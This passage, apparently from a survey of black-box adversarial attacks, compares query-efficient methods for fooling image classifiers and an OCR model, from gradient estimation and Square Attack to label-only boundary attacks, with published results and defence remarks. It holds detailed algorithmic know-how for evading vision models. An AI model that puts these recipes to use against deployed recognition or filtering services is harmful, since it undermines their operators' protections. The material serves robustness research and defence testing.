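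*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests the claim in a hard case. It attacks DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns a picture of a page into text. The attacker sees only the text and computes the loss by comparing it with the text that the model produced from the unaltered page. If the two texts have lengths a and b and M characters in matching passages, their similarity is 2M/(a + b), which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

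Sun and colleagues estimated each gradient from four Gaussian directions. Each step took eight queries for the estimate and one to check the result. With a limit of 20 steps and one query for the original page, an attack used at most 181 queries. No pixel could change by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and an attack counted as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or less.

None of the nine English pages in the pilot reached that threshold. The targeted attacks, which tried to change chosen passages on Chinese pages, did not change the output at all. The best result came from a demonstration page outside the pilot, where the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model began repeating itself, and the similarity dropped to 0.057.

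The number of queries per step did not depend on d, but the accuracy of each step fell as d grew. For a colour image 1,024 pixels on a side, which has about 3.1 million coordinates, the formula gives a cosine of 0.001 for four directions, only twice the typical size for a random guess, and 0.005 for all 80 directions of a full attack combined. To reach the 0.15 for the median attack of Ilyas and colleagues, an attacker would need about 68,000 directions, or 135,000 queries.

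The size of the image may not be the only reason for the failure. Every query passed through 8-bit rounding and JPEG compression, which can erase small changes. The output text can also stay the same when the image changes slightly, which makes the measured slope zero. Sun and colleagues had also not yet measured how much the output varies on an unaltered page. They acknowledge that their method needs many queries, even though the number of queries per step does not depend on the image's size.

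## Saving queries with prior knowledge, and searching without gradients (2018 to 2026)

Random directions are close to the best choice for an attacker who assumes nothing about the gradient, so saving queries requires some prior knowledge of it. The usual assumption in signal processing is sparsity, meaning that a few components hold most of the signal. *Prior Convictions* reports that the gradients of Inception v3 are not sparse in pixels, wavelets or principal components, but that they have two other regularities an attacker can use.

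### What an attacker can know in advance

The true gradients at consecutive steps of an NES attack were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. An attacker who estimates each gradient from scratch is therefore mostly repeating the previous measurement.

Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar rates, so averaging the gradient within square tiles leaves its direction roughly unchanged. The attacker can then estimate one rate per tile and colour. For an image 299 pixels on a side, tiles six pixels wide reduce the number of coordinates from 268,203 to about 7,500, or 36 times fewer. An estimate from k random directions in d coordinates has a cosine of roughly √(k/d) with the gradient, so this cosine rises about sixfold within the tiled space. Tiling therefore helps whenever the cosine between the tiled and true gradients is above about one sixth.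 If that cosine were 0.5, an estimate from 100 directions would have a cosine of 0.06 with the true gradient, compared with 0.02 without tiles.

### The bandit attack

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used methods from bandit optimization, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the loss of the chosen option, to exploit both regularities. Their attack keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. Each step has four parts.

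1. Draw a random direction u in the tiled space and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Move the image a short distance h along each variant and query the target, which gives the losses $L_+$ and $L_-$.
3. Update the guess:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L_+ - L_-}{\delta h}\,u.$$

4. Move the image one step along v, and carry v over to the next step.

(The published pseudocode has the two losses in the opposite order, which would steer v away from the gradient.) If the loss is linear over these distances, the fraction equals twice the slope along u, so each update adds a single-direction estimate to v. The guess is a running sum of all the attack's measurements, and it goes out of date only as fast as the gradient changes direction. Each step takes two queries, whereas NES used 100 per step in the $\ell_\infty$ comparison. For $\ell_\infty$ limits, a different update rule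 keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1.

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Norm | Failures | Average queries, all successes | Average queries, images that NES also solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | $\ell_\infty$ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, earlier gradients only | $\ell_\infty$ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
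| Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | $\ell_\infty$ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | $\ell_2$ | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandit, earlier gradients only | $\ell_2$ | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | $\ell_2$ | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Averaging queries over only the successful attacks can make a better attack look worse, because its average includes difficult images on which the weaker attack gave up. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, carrying the guess forward takes 30% fewer queries when compared on the same images, though the averages over successes show almost no saving. The gains also depend on tuning. With settings chosen for Inception v3, the full bandit attack failed more often than NES on VGG16 under the $\ell_2$ limit (17.2% against 11.6%).

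### Searching a smaller space

AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues' successor to ZOO, also searches a smaller space. It optimises a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list into a full-sized change to the image. The decoder is either interpolation, as in ZOO, or the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker trains the autoencoder on other images, without querying the target.

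Within this space, AutoZOOM replaces ZOO's coordinate differences with a difference along one random direction, which reduces the queries per step from 256 to two. Once it has found an adversarial example, it averages over more directions to make the perturbation smaller.

Tu and colleagues report that AutoZOOM needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO to reach its first success. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, the average fell from 2.23 million to 13,525. However, the version of ZOO they tested already searched a compressed space of the same size, so most of this saving comes from the random directions. They also ran AutoZOOM with and without compression. Compression reduced queries by 35 to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by at least 95% on ImageNet, where the uncompressed attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. The autoencoder made little difference on ImageNet, since plain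 interpolation needed 14,229 queries. By Tu and colleagues' measure, AutoZOOM's first adversarial examples for ImageNet were about three times as distorted as ZOO's.

### A substitute's gradient as a guide

A substitute model offers a more specific guess at the gradient than tiles do. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, tilt the random directions towards it. Let v now be the substitute's gradient, scaled to length 1. Each direction is

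$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w,$$

where w is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. With λ = 1, the attacker trusts the substitute completely, and with λ = 1/d the directions are as random as before.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the two models' gradients. One query along v, compared with the loss at the current image, gives the target's slope in that direction, which equals α times the length of the target's gradient. The attacker estimates that length from the slopes along ten random directions, and repeats the estimate every ten steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that with q directions per step, the best choice is λ = 1 as soon as

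$$\alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}.$$

With 50 directions and 268,203 coordinates, the threshold is a cosine of 0.019, or an angle of 88.9 degrees, so a substitute can be a better guide than 50 random measurements even when its gradient is almost at right angles to the target's.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-152 as the substitute, a cap of 10,000 queries and an $\ell_2$ limit of √(0.001d), which is about 16 for Inception v3. On Inception v3, successful untargeted attacks took an average of 1,309 queries with plain random directions, 745 with the substitute, and 649 with the substitute and tiles. On ResNet-50, which is more similar to the substitute, the averages were 673, 265 and 232. The bandit attack averaged 874 queries on Inception v3 and 512 on ResNet-50. The substitute helped most at the start of an attack, and its gradient became less aligned with the target's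 as the image changed.

Relying even more on the substitute saves more queries. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, do not estimate the target's gradient. Their attack takes a step along the substitute's gradient, queries the target, and keeps the step if the loss improves. If it doesn't, the attack tries the opposite direction. If both fail, it tries random mixtures of the gradients of the substitute's 1,000 class scores until one helps, then returns to the loss gradient. To a first approximation, the substitute's scores change only along these mixtures, which span at most 1,000 dimensions.

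With ResNet-152 as the substitute, the usual $\ell_2$ limit of √(0.001d) and a cap of 10,000 queries, the attack needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3. It succeeded on at least 98.6% of images for each model. Without the random mixtures, the success rates fell to 58.6%, 75.9% and 38.3%, respectively. Using four substitutes halved the median on Inception v3 to 9 queries.

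These counts are for an attacker with an unusually good substitute, since all the networks had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Lord and colleagues take no position on whether such an attacker is realistic, and regard their result mainly as evidence that the networks learn similar functions. They also found that an attack's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Changing the step length and the number of directions in the attack of Cheng and colleagues cut its median query count on Inception v3 from 282 to 90.

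*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) uses the substitute's whole loss function, not just its gradient, as a first guess at the target's, and corrects that guess as the target returns scores.

### Keeping any change that helps

The rule of trying a step and keeping it if it helps comes from SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues presented in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and wrote in under 20 lines of code. SimBA uses no substitute model. It draws directions from a fixed set, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and never uses one twice. For each direction, it first adds a step of fixed length s to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to the next direction.

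On the three-input classifier from earlier, with directions along the coordinates and s = 0.35, the attack starts by adding 0.35 to the first input. This raises the probability of class A, so the attack subtracts 0.35 instead, which lowers the logit from 1.2 to 0.5. Adding 0.35 to the second input lowers the logit to 0.15. Adding it to the third raises the logit, so the attack subtracts it instead, which lowers the logit to −0.025 and changes the label. This takes six queries, including one at the start. Forward differences need five, four for the gradient and one to check the result, so the search saves nothing here.

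It also loses very little in high dimensions, although it records only whether each step helped. Suppose that the loss is a straight line, its gradient has length G, and the attacker has n queries and may change the image by a Euclidean length R. An attacker who spends all the queries on n/2 pairs of random directions gets an estimate with a cosine of √(n/2d), and one step of length R along it changes the loss by

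$$0.71\,RG\sqrt{n/d}.$$

An attacker who adds or subtracts needs 1.5 queries per direction on average, and so takes 2n/3 steps. The average slope along a random direction, ignoring its sign, is 0.8G/√d. Because the steps are at right angles, T of them have a combined length of s√T, so each can have length R/√(2n/3). Together they change the loss by

$$0.65\,RG\sqrt{n/d},$$

or 92% of what estimation achieves.

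On a real network, searching has advantages that can outweigh the missing 8%. An attacker who estimates the gradient queries the target at points too close to the image to change its label, then takes a step without having measured its effect. In a search, every query tests a full-sized step, so the attacker sees its actual effect, including any curvature in the loss, and can stop as soon as one succeeds. The attacker can also choose directions to which networks are sensitive. On ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a step lowered the probability of the true class for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of low-frequency wave patterns.

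Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with steps of 0.2 and no limit on the total change. They capped each attack at 10,000 steps, which allows up to 20,000 queries. With single pixels, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images, with an average of 1,665 queries, a median of 944 and an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.98. With wave patterns, it succeeded on 97.8% of images, with an average of 1,283 queries, a median of 582 and an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.06. In targeted attacks capped at 30,000 steps, the median was 4,854 queries with wave patterns and 7,038 with single pixels. The single-pixel attacks always succeeded, but the wave-pattern attacks still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, perhaps because some images have no adversarial example among the smoothest patterns.

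Their table lists the bandit attack at 5,251 queries and an 80.5% success rate on ResNet-50, whereas *Prior Convictions* reports 993 queries and 90.3% for the same norm and architecture, with a 10,000-query cap. Differences this large between two runs of one attack make comparisons across papers unreliable.

### Square Attack

SimBA can't correct a step that later turns out to be a poor one, because all later directions are at right angles to it. Its steps are also small, so it uses up the permitted change slowly. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, removed both restrictions. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit ε, their attack works like this:

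1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, which is 67 pixels on a side for Inception v3.
3. For each colour, choose a random sign and set the change everywhere in the square to +ε or −ε, overwriting what was there.
4. Query the target. Keep the new square if it narrows the true class's lead over the strongest other class, and otherwise restore the old values.
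5. Repeat with new squares, halving their area on a fixed schedule, until the label changes.

Each trial takes one query, and every candidate changes almost every pixel by the full amount allowed. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, where a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest, the attack removes the change from one window and adds the freed amount to another.

Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image. A filter responds most when the changed pixels fill its field of view. If the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square completely covers a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers it in 14, and a 2 by 18 strip covers it in none.

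Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much the shape of the changes matters in attacks on ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. With the same acceptance rule, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, changing squares with independent signs took 153, and changing squares with one sign per colour took 73. Replacing the stripes with random noise raised the average from 73 to 91. The acceptance rule alone accounts for only part of the attack's efficiency. Much of the rest comes from prior knowledge about convolutional networks, which is built into the choice of candidates.

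They compared the attack with others on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with a cap of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the average and median number of queries and the failure rate for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Limit | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 957; 218; 3.4% | 727; 136; 1.4% | 394; 36; 2.0% |
| Square Attack | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 197; 24; 0.3% | 73; 11; 0.0% | 31; 1; 0.0% |
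| Bandit | $\ell_2$, 5 | 1,486; 660; 9.8% | 939; 392; 6.8% | 511; 196; 10.2% |
| SimBA, wave patterns | $\ell_2$, 5 | 651; 564; 35.5% | 582; 467; 12.7% | 452; 360; 7.9% |
| Square Attack | $\ell_2$, 5 | 1,100; 385; 7.1% | 616; 170; 0.7% | 377; 109; 0.8% |

The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, SimBA's query count on Inception v3 is lower only because it failed on over a third of the images. On the images where all three attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

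### Reusing old queries

Square Attack discards a square that doesn't help and makes no further use of that query. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for general black-box optimisation that stores past queries and reuses them to estimate the loss's curvature. This reduces the random error without new queries. The stored points were sampled around earlier positions, so the method weights each by its likelihood of being sampled around the current one.

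For Gaussian clouds of width h, moving the centre by a distance r gives the logarithm of these weights a standard deviation of r/h, so reuse works while r is no larger than about h. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues used a width of 0.001 and moved each pixel by 0.01. Over all pixels, a single step moved the centre by more than 5,000 widths, which would put nearly all the weight on one old query.

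*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) avoids weights by fitting a model to the stored answers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Here an action is a change to the image, and the reward is the logarithm of the strongest wrong class's probability minus that of the true class. A small network called the critic learns to predict the reward from the change. The attack draws its next candidate from the actor, which is a bell curve for each coordinate with an adjustable mean and width.

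After each query, the attack, called RIBA, updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. These updates use all the query results so far and require no further queries to the target. The critic is in effect a substitute model of the target near one image. It has only six hidden units, but the attacker can compute its gradient exactly. The table gives the average number of queries, with medians in brackets, for untargeted attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit and a cap of 10,000 queries.

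| Target and limit | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 233 (116) | 147 (67) | 107 (50) |
| Inception v3 on ImageNet, 0.05 | 1,567 (1,021) | 221 (31) | 239 (66) |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 0.05 | 1,154 (690) | 204 (102) | 311 (79) |

RIBA and Square Attack succeeded on at least 99% of images in every case. RIBA's clearest advantage is on the network for which Krone and colleagues tuned it. On ImageNet, Square Attack still needs fewer queries on average, seven years after it appeared. Its median query count more than tripled on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which Krone and colleagues attribute to stripes designed for convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, RIBA needed an average of 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779, so learning from the results of earlier queries seems to help most when the first attempts fail.

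RIBA can also send candidates in batches. With batches of eight, it needed 24 batches on CIFAR-10 instead of 107 single queries. That saves waiting time but raises the total to about 190 queries, so it doesn't help an attacker who pays per query.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) takes its prior knowledge from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The attack searches inside this model and uses 360 or 720 queries per image. Such a prior can also hinder an attack. In a test on a small artificial problem, an attack using NES estimates from eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step moved the sample back towards its original class.

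## Attacks that see only the predicted label (2018 to 2026)

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't measure a slope by ordinary finite differences, because a small change to an image almost never changes its label. The three-input classifier labels (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) as A and still returns A when any one input moves by 0.01 in either direction, so every finite difference is zero. A larger interval hardly helps. Changing the label by moving one input alone would require lowering the first to 0, raising the second to 1.4, or lowering the third to −2, and the last two are not valid pixel values. Even if two queries land on opposite sides of the boundary, the labels differ by one whole step however steep the loss is, so the quotient depends only on the interval.

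Label-only attacks therefore measure at the decision boundary, where tiny moves do change the label. Most start from an image that already has the wrong label, even if it barely resembles the original, and then move it closer to the original.

### Survival under noise as a score

Ilyas and colleagues built their label-only attack on their attack for models that return only the top class and its score. The underlying attack starts from a photograph of the target class, because the model would not otherwise return that class's score. It then alternates between tightening the limit on the distance from the original image, as long as the target class stays on top, and raising the target's score with an NES gradient estimate so that the limit can be tightened again. The limit begins at 0.5 per pixel, and by the time it reaches 0.05, the image looks like the original.

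When the score is hidden too, the attack adds random noise to the image m times and counts how often the target label survives:

$$\hat S(x) = \frac{\text{number of noisy copies of } x \text{ with the target label}}{m}.$$

If 35 of 50 copies keep the label, the score is 0.7. The score is an average over nearby images, like the smoothed loss, so it has a slope that NES can estimate, even though the label has none.

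The slope exists only in a very thin layer around the decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.001 at random. Most of that noise runs parallel to the boundary, so it typically moves the image only about 0.0006 towards or away from it. At a distance of 0.005, practically every noisy copy gets the same label. The attack therefore has to stay right at the boundary. Each NES gradient estimate uses 50 images, and the attack queries 50 noisy copies of each, which makes 2,500 queries per gradient. The success rate was 93.6% with the top score and 90% with the label alone, but the median number of queries rose 54-fold, from 49,624 to 2.7 million, nearly all because of the 50 copies.

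### A random walk along the boundary

At about the same time, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which does not estimate gradients.

1. Start from random noise that the model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, from a photograph of the target class.
2. Move the image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
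3. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts its step lengths as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary curves over that distance, and the attack shortens the moves. It has converged when the steps towards the original input shrink to zero.

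On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change was about half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. It was a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box attack, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Averaged over 20 images, the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million forward passes, compared with 16,000 passes each way for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. Much of the Boundary Attack's computation goes into the last refinements. In one targeted example, people could clearly recognise the original cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

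Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name each returned. A few of the changes to the images were as small as those made against the ImageNet networks, but most were much larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

### The distance to the boundary as a loss

The Boundary Attack throws away the moves it rejects. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to use ordinary finite differences instead, by changing what the attacker measures. For a direction θ from the original image $x_0$, let

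$$g(\theta) = \text{the smallest } \lambda > 0 \text{ for which } x_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ has the wrong label}.$$

In the three-input classifier, this distance is 0.6 along the first input alone but 0.524 along the gradient. Turning the direction slightly usually changes the distance only slightly, so g is continuous even though the label changes abruptly. The smallest adversarial change lies in the direction that minimises g.

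A binary search measures g using labels alone. The attacker queries the midpoint between a point with the right label and one with the wrong label, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Reducing an uncertainty of 1 to 0.0001 takes 14 queries. The attack, called OPT, then estimates the gradient of g from random directions u, averaging

$$\frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

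over 20 of them, with an interval β of 0.005. As with rounded scores, dividing by a small interval magnifies errors. If each distance is wrong by up to 0.0001, the slope can be wrong by 0.04. One gradient estimate at that precision takes about 300 queries.

Cheng, Le and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet photographs. After about 127,000 queries, OPT's changes had an average Euclidean length of 4.71, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after 123,000. The average fell to 3.11 for OPT after 237,000 queries and to 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after 261,000. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 1.94. Cheng, Le and colleagues say that this attack had looked no better than the Boundary Attack in the earlier comparison because Brendel and colleagues had used a single value of the constant c instead of searching for the best one. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10,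 however, OPT ended slightly behind the Boundary Attack.

Because the method needs only labels, it also works on models that have no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. On handwritten digits, the attack fooled the trees with an average change of 0.61 after 5,125 queries and 0.55 after 32,230. The trees were easier to fool than the neural network for the same task, which needed a change of about 1.0 even in a white-box attack.

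### One query per direction

Measuring how much the distance changes requires a binary search, but finding out whether it grows or shrinks takes one query. The attacker turns the direction slightly, keeps the old distance and looks at the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is now closer. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, used this to build the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \text{sign}\big(g(\theta + \beta u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\,u_q$$

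with Q = 200, leaving binary search for the end of each step.

The estimate loses surprisingly little by ignoring the size of each slope. For q random directions at right angles to one another, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate that its squared cosine with the true gradient averages

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right).$$

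With exact slopes, the average would be q/d, so the signs alone retain about 64% of the squared cosine, or 80% of the cosine. For an image with 150,528 coordinates, 200 signs give a cosine of 0.029, and 200 exact slopes would give 0.036. But if each slope takes ten queries, 200 queries give only 20 slopes and a cosine of 0.012.

On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an average change of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, while OPT was still at 16.77 and the Boundary Attack at 17.40. After 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached 1.21, smaller than the 1.51 of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The white-box attack, as run here, had therefore not found the smallest changes. Seeing only labels can't be an advantage, because an attacker who has the parameters can also run Sign-OPT.

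### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also take one label per random direction, but they use the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces at the current image. Each round has three parts. A binary search between the current image and the original finds the boundary. From that point x, the attack makes B short moves of length δ in random directions $u_b$ and averages the directions, weighted by the labels:

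$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is 1 if the label is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, is the target) and −1 otherwise. Finally, the attack takes a step along this average, deeper into the region with the wrong label, and begins the next round from there.

An example with two pixels, a and b, shows how this brings the image closer to the original. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" if 2a + b is greater than 1 and "cat" otherwise. The original image, (0.2, 0.1), is labeled "cat". The nearest point on the boundary is (0.4, 0.2), at a distance of 0.224, but the attacker doesn't know this.

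The attacker starts from (0.2, 1.0), which the classifier calls a dog, and searches along the line between the two images. Queries at b = 0.55, 0.775 and 0.6625 return cat, dog and dog. After eight queries the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 0.599 and 0.603, which puts the image at about (0.2, 0.6), a distance of 0.5 from the original. Four short moves from there give these labels:

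| Direction u | Label | Weight times u |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | dog | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | dog | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | cat | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0, −1) | cat | (0, 1) |
| Average | | (0.5, 0.1) |

The true gradient of 2a + b is (2, 1), and the average is within about 15 degrees of it. In the first round, the step is as long as the distance to the original, 0.5, and takes the image to (0.69, 0.70), which is still classified as a dog. A new binary search from there towards the original meets the boundary at (0.355, 0.289), reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0.245, close to the minimum. The step itself moved the image away from the original, but the line back then crossed the boundary at a point closer to the original.

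The average is useful only if the moves return both labels. A binary search always stops slightly short of the boundary. Images have a large number of dimensions d, so a random move of length δ typically goes only about δ/√d towards the boundary. If the search stops too early, every move returns the same label. The attack therefore searches very precisely, which takes about 26 queries for a colour image 224 pixels on a side. It also subtracts the average label from each weight. If 90 of 100 moves return the wrong label, their weights fall from 1 to 0.2, and those of the other ten fall from −1 to −1.8.

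For the same image at a distance of 10 from the original, the recommended moves have a Euclidean length of less than 0.001, so they would be lost in an 8-bit file. Against a service that accepts only such files, an attacker would need much longer moves, which would make the estimate less accurate wherever the boundary curves.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared three attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, again with a ResNet-50 as the target. The table gives the median Euclidean size of the change to the image after a given number of queries.

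| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Targeted HopSkipJump matched the distances of white-box attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, but had not matched them after 25,000 on ImageNet. Part of the difficulty is that the attack starts from a random photograph of the target class, which may lead it to a poor part of the boundary.

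Here the Boundary Attack has overtaken OPT by the 20,000-query mark, whereas Cheng, Le and colleagues found OPT ahead at much larger query counts. Comparisons between label-only attacks evidently depend on starting images and settings, as do comparisons between score-based attacks. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump about equally efficient, with HopSkipJump slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ending with a smaller change to the image.

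### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Later attacks mostly add the same kinds of prior knowledge that helped score-based attacks need fewer queries. QEBA, from 2020, is HopSkipJump with random directions drawn from a smaller space, such as the space of smooth patterns. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It combines the current direction with a record of earlier moves and estimates the gradient at the resulting point, slightly ahead of the current one. A variant, PARS-OPT, also measures slopes along the gradients of substitute models.

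Xu and colleagues tested their attacks and 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives some of their results for Inception-v4, measured by the average Euclidean size of the change to the photograph. A common limit on this change for images of this size is 16.4.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
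| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT with two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges faster than Sign-OPT when g is smooth and convex. Its error falls as 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. In the untargeted attacks on this network, however, momentum alone did not help. Reducing the search space from 268,203 coordinates to 9,408 helped far more, as did the substitutes. In the targeted attacks, the substitutes helped much less and the smaller space gave the best result. This fits the earlier finding that attacks aimed at a chosen label seldom transfer.

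Substitutes helped most against CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT brought the change below the limit for 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT for 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two substitutes for 78.8%.

Other attacks are designed for $\ell_\infty$ limits. RayS (2020) searches only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then of smaller ones, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same objective for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack must first find a direction of this kind that reaches the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the signs of the difference between the original image and a photograph of the target class. On ImageNet, this direction reached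 the target class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the photograph came from another class.

GuidedRay raises the odds of finding a working direction by trying many versions of the photograph, with added noise, rotation, cropping or altered colours. It uses one query to test each resulting direction, then uses RayS's search to refine the first one that works. On CIFAR-10, a set of 200 varied directions contained a working one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a set of 200 similar ones.

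Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 0.03, and the best of the five other attacks tested succeeded on 69.5%. The ImageNet limit was 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness steps, which is four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed. With that limit, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none. GuidedRay's rate rose to 77.4% when it used 30 photographs of the target class instead of one. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images, and the other attacks tested on at most 1.3%.

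### What hiding the scores buys a defender

Hiding the scores does not prevent attacks, but it makes them take more queries. The increase depends on the attacker's goal and the quality of the attack. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the median number of queries rose by a factor of more than 230 when the attacker saw only the label instead of all the class scores. The gap has since become much smaller for untargeted attacks. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached a median change of 2.30 after 5,000 queries, while SimBA, which uses a score, averaged 1,283 queries for an average change of 3.06. The ratio is closer to four than to 230, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to give an exact figure.

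The cosine formulas help to explain why. With n queries, central differences of a score give a squared cosine of about 0.5n/d, and labels at the boundary give about 0.64n/d. Once the attacker is at the boundary, labels therefore estimate the gradient's direction at least as well per query as scores used in this way. The attacker uses the extra queries to find the boundary, return to it after every step, and reduce a large initial change.

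Targeted attacks on large images remain much harder without scores, as the ImageNet results for HopSkipJump and GuidedRay show. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that label-only attacks all need many queries near the decision boundary, so to defend itself a service might limit such queries or answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. A long series of nearly identical images may also reveal the attack.

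## Estimated gradients as a test of defences (2018 to 2026)

If a black-box attack fools a model on images where a gradient attack failed, the model's gradients are masked. Adversarial examples existed for those images, but the gradients did not lead to them. Researchers therefore run black-box attacks even when they know all of a model's parameters, to check whether its gradients are masked. Queries in such a test require only computing time.

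### How a defence hides its gradients

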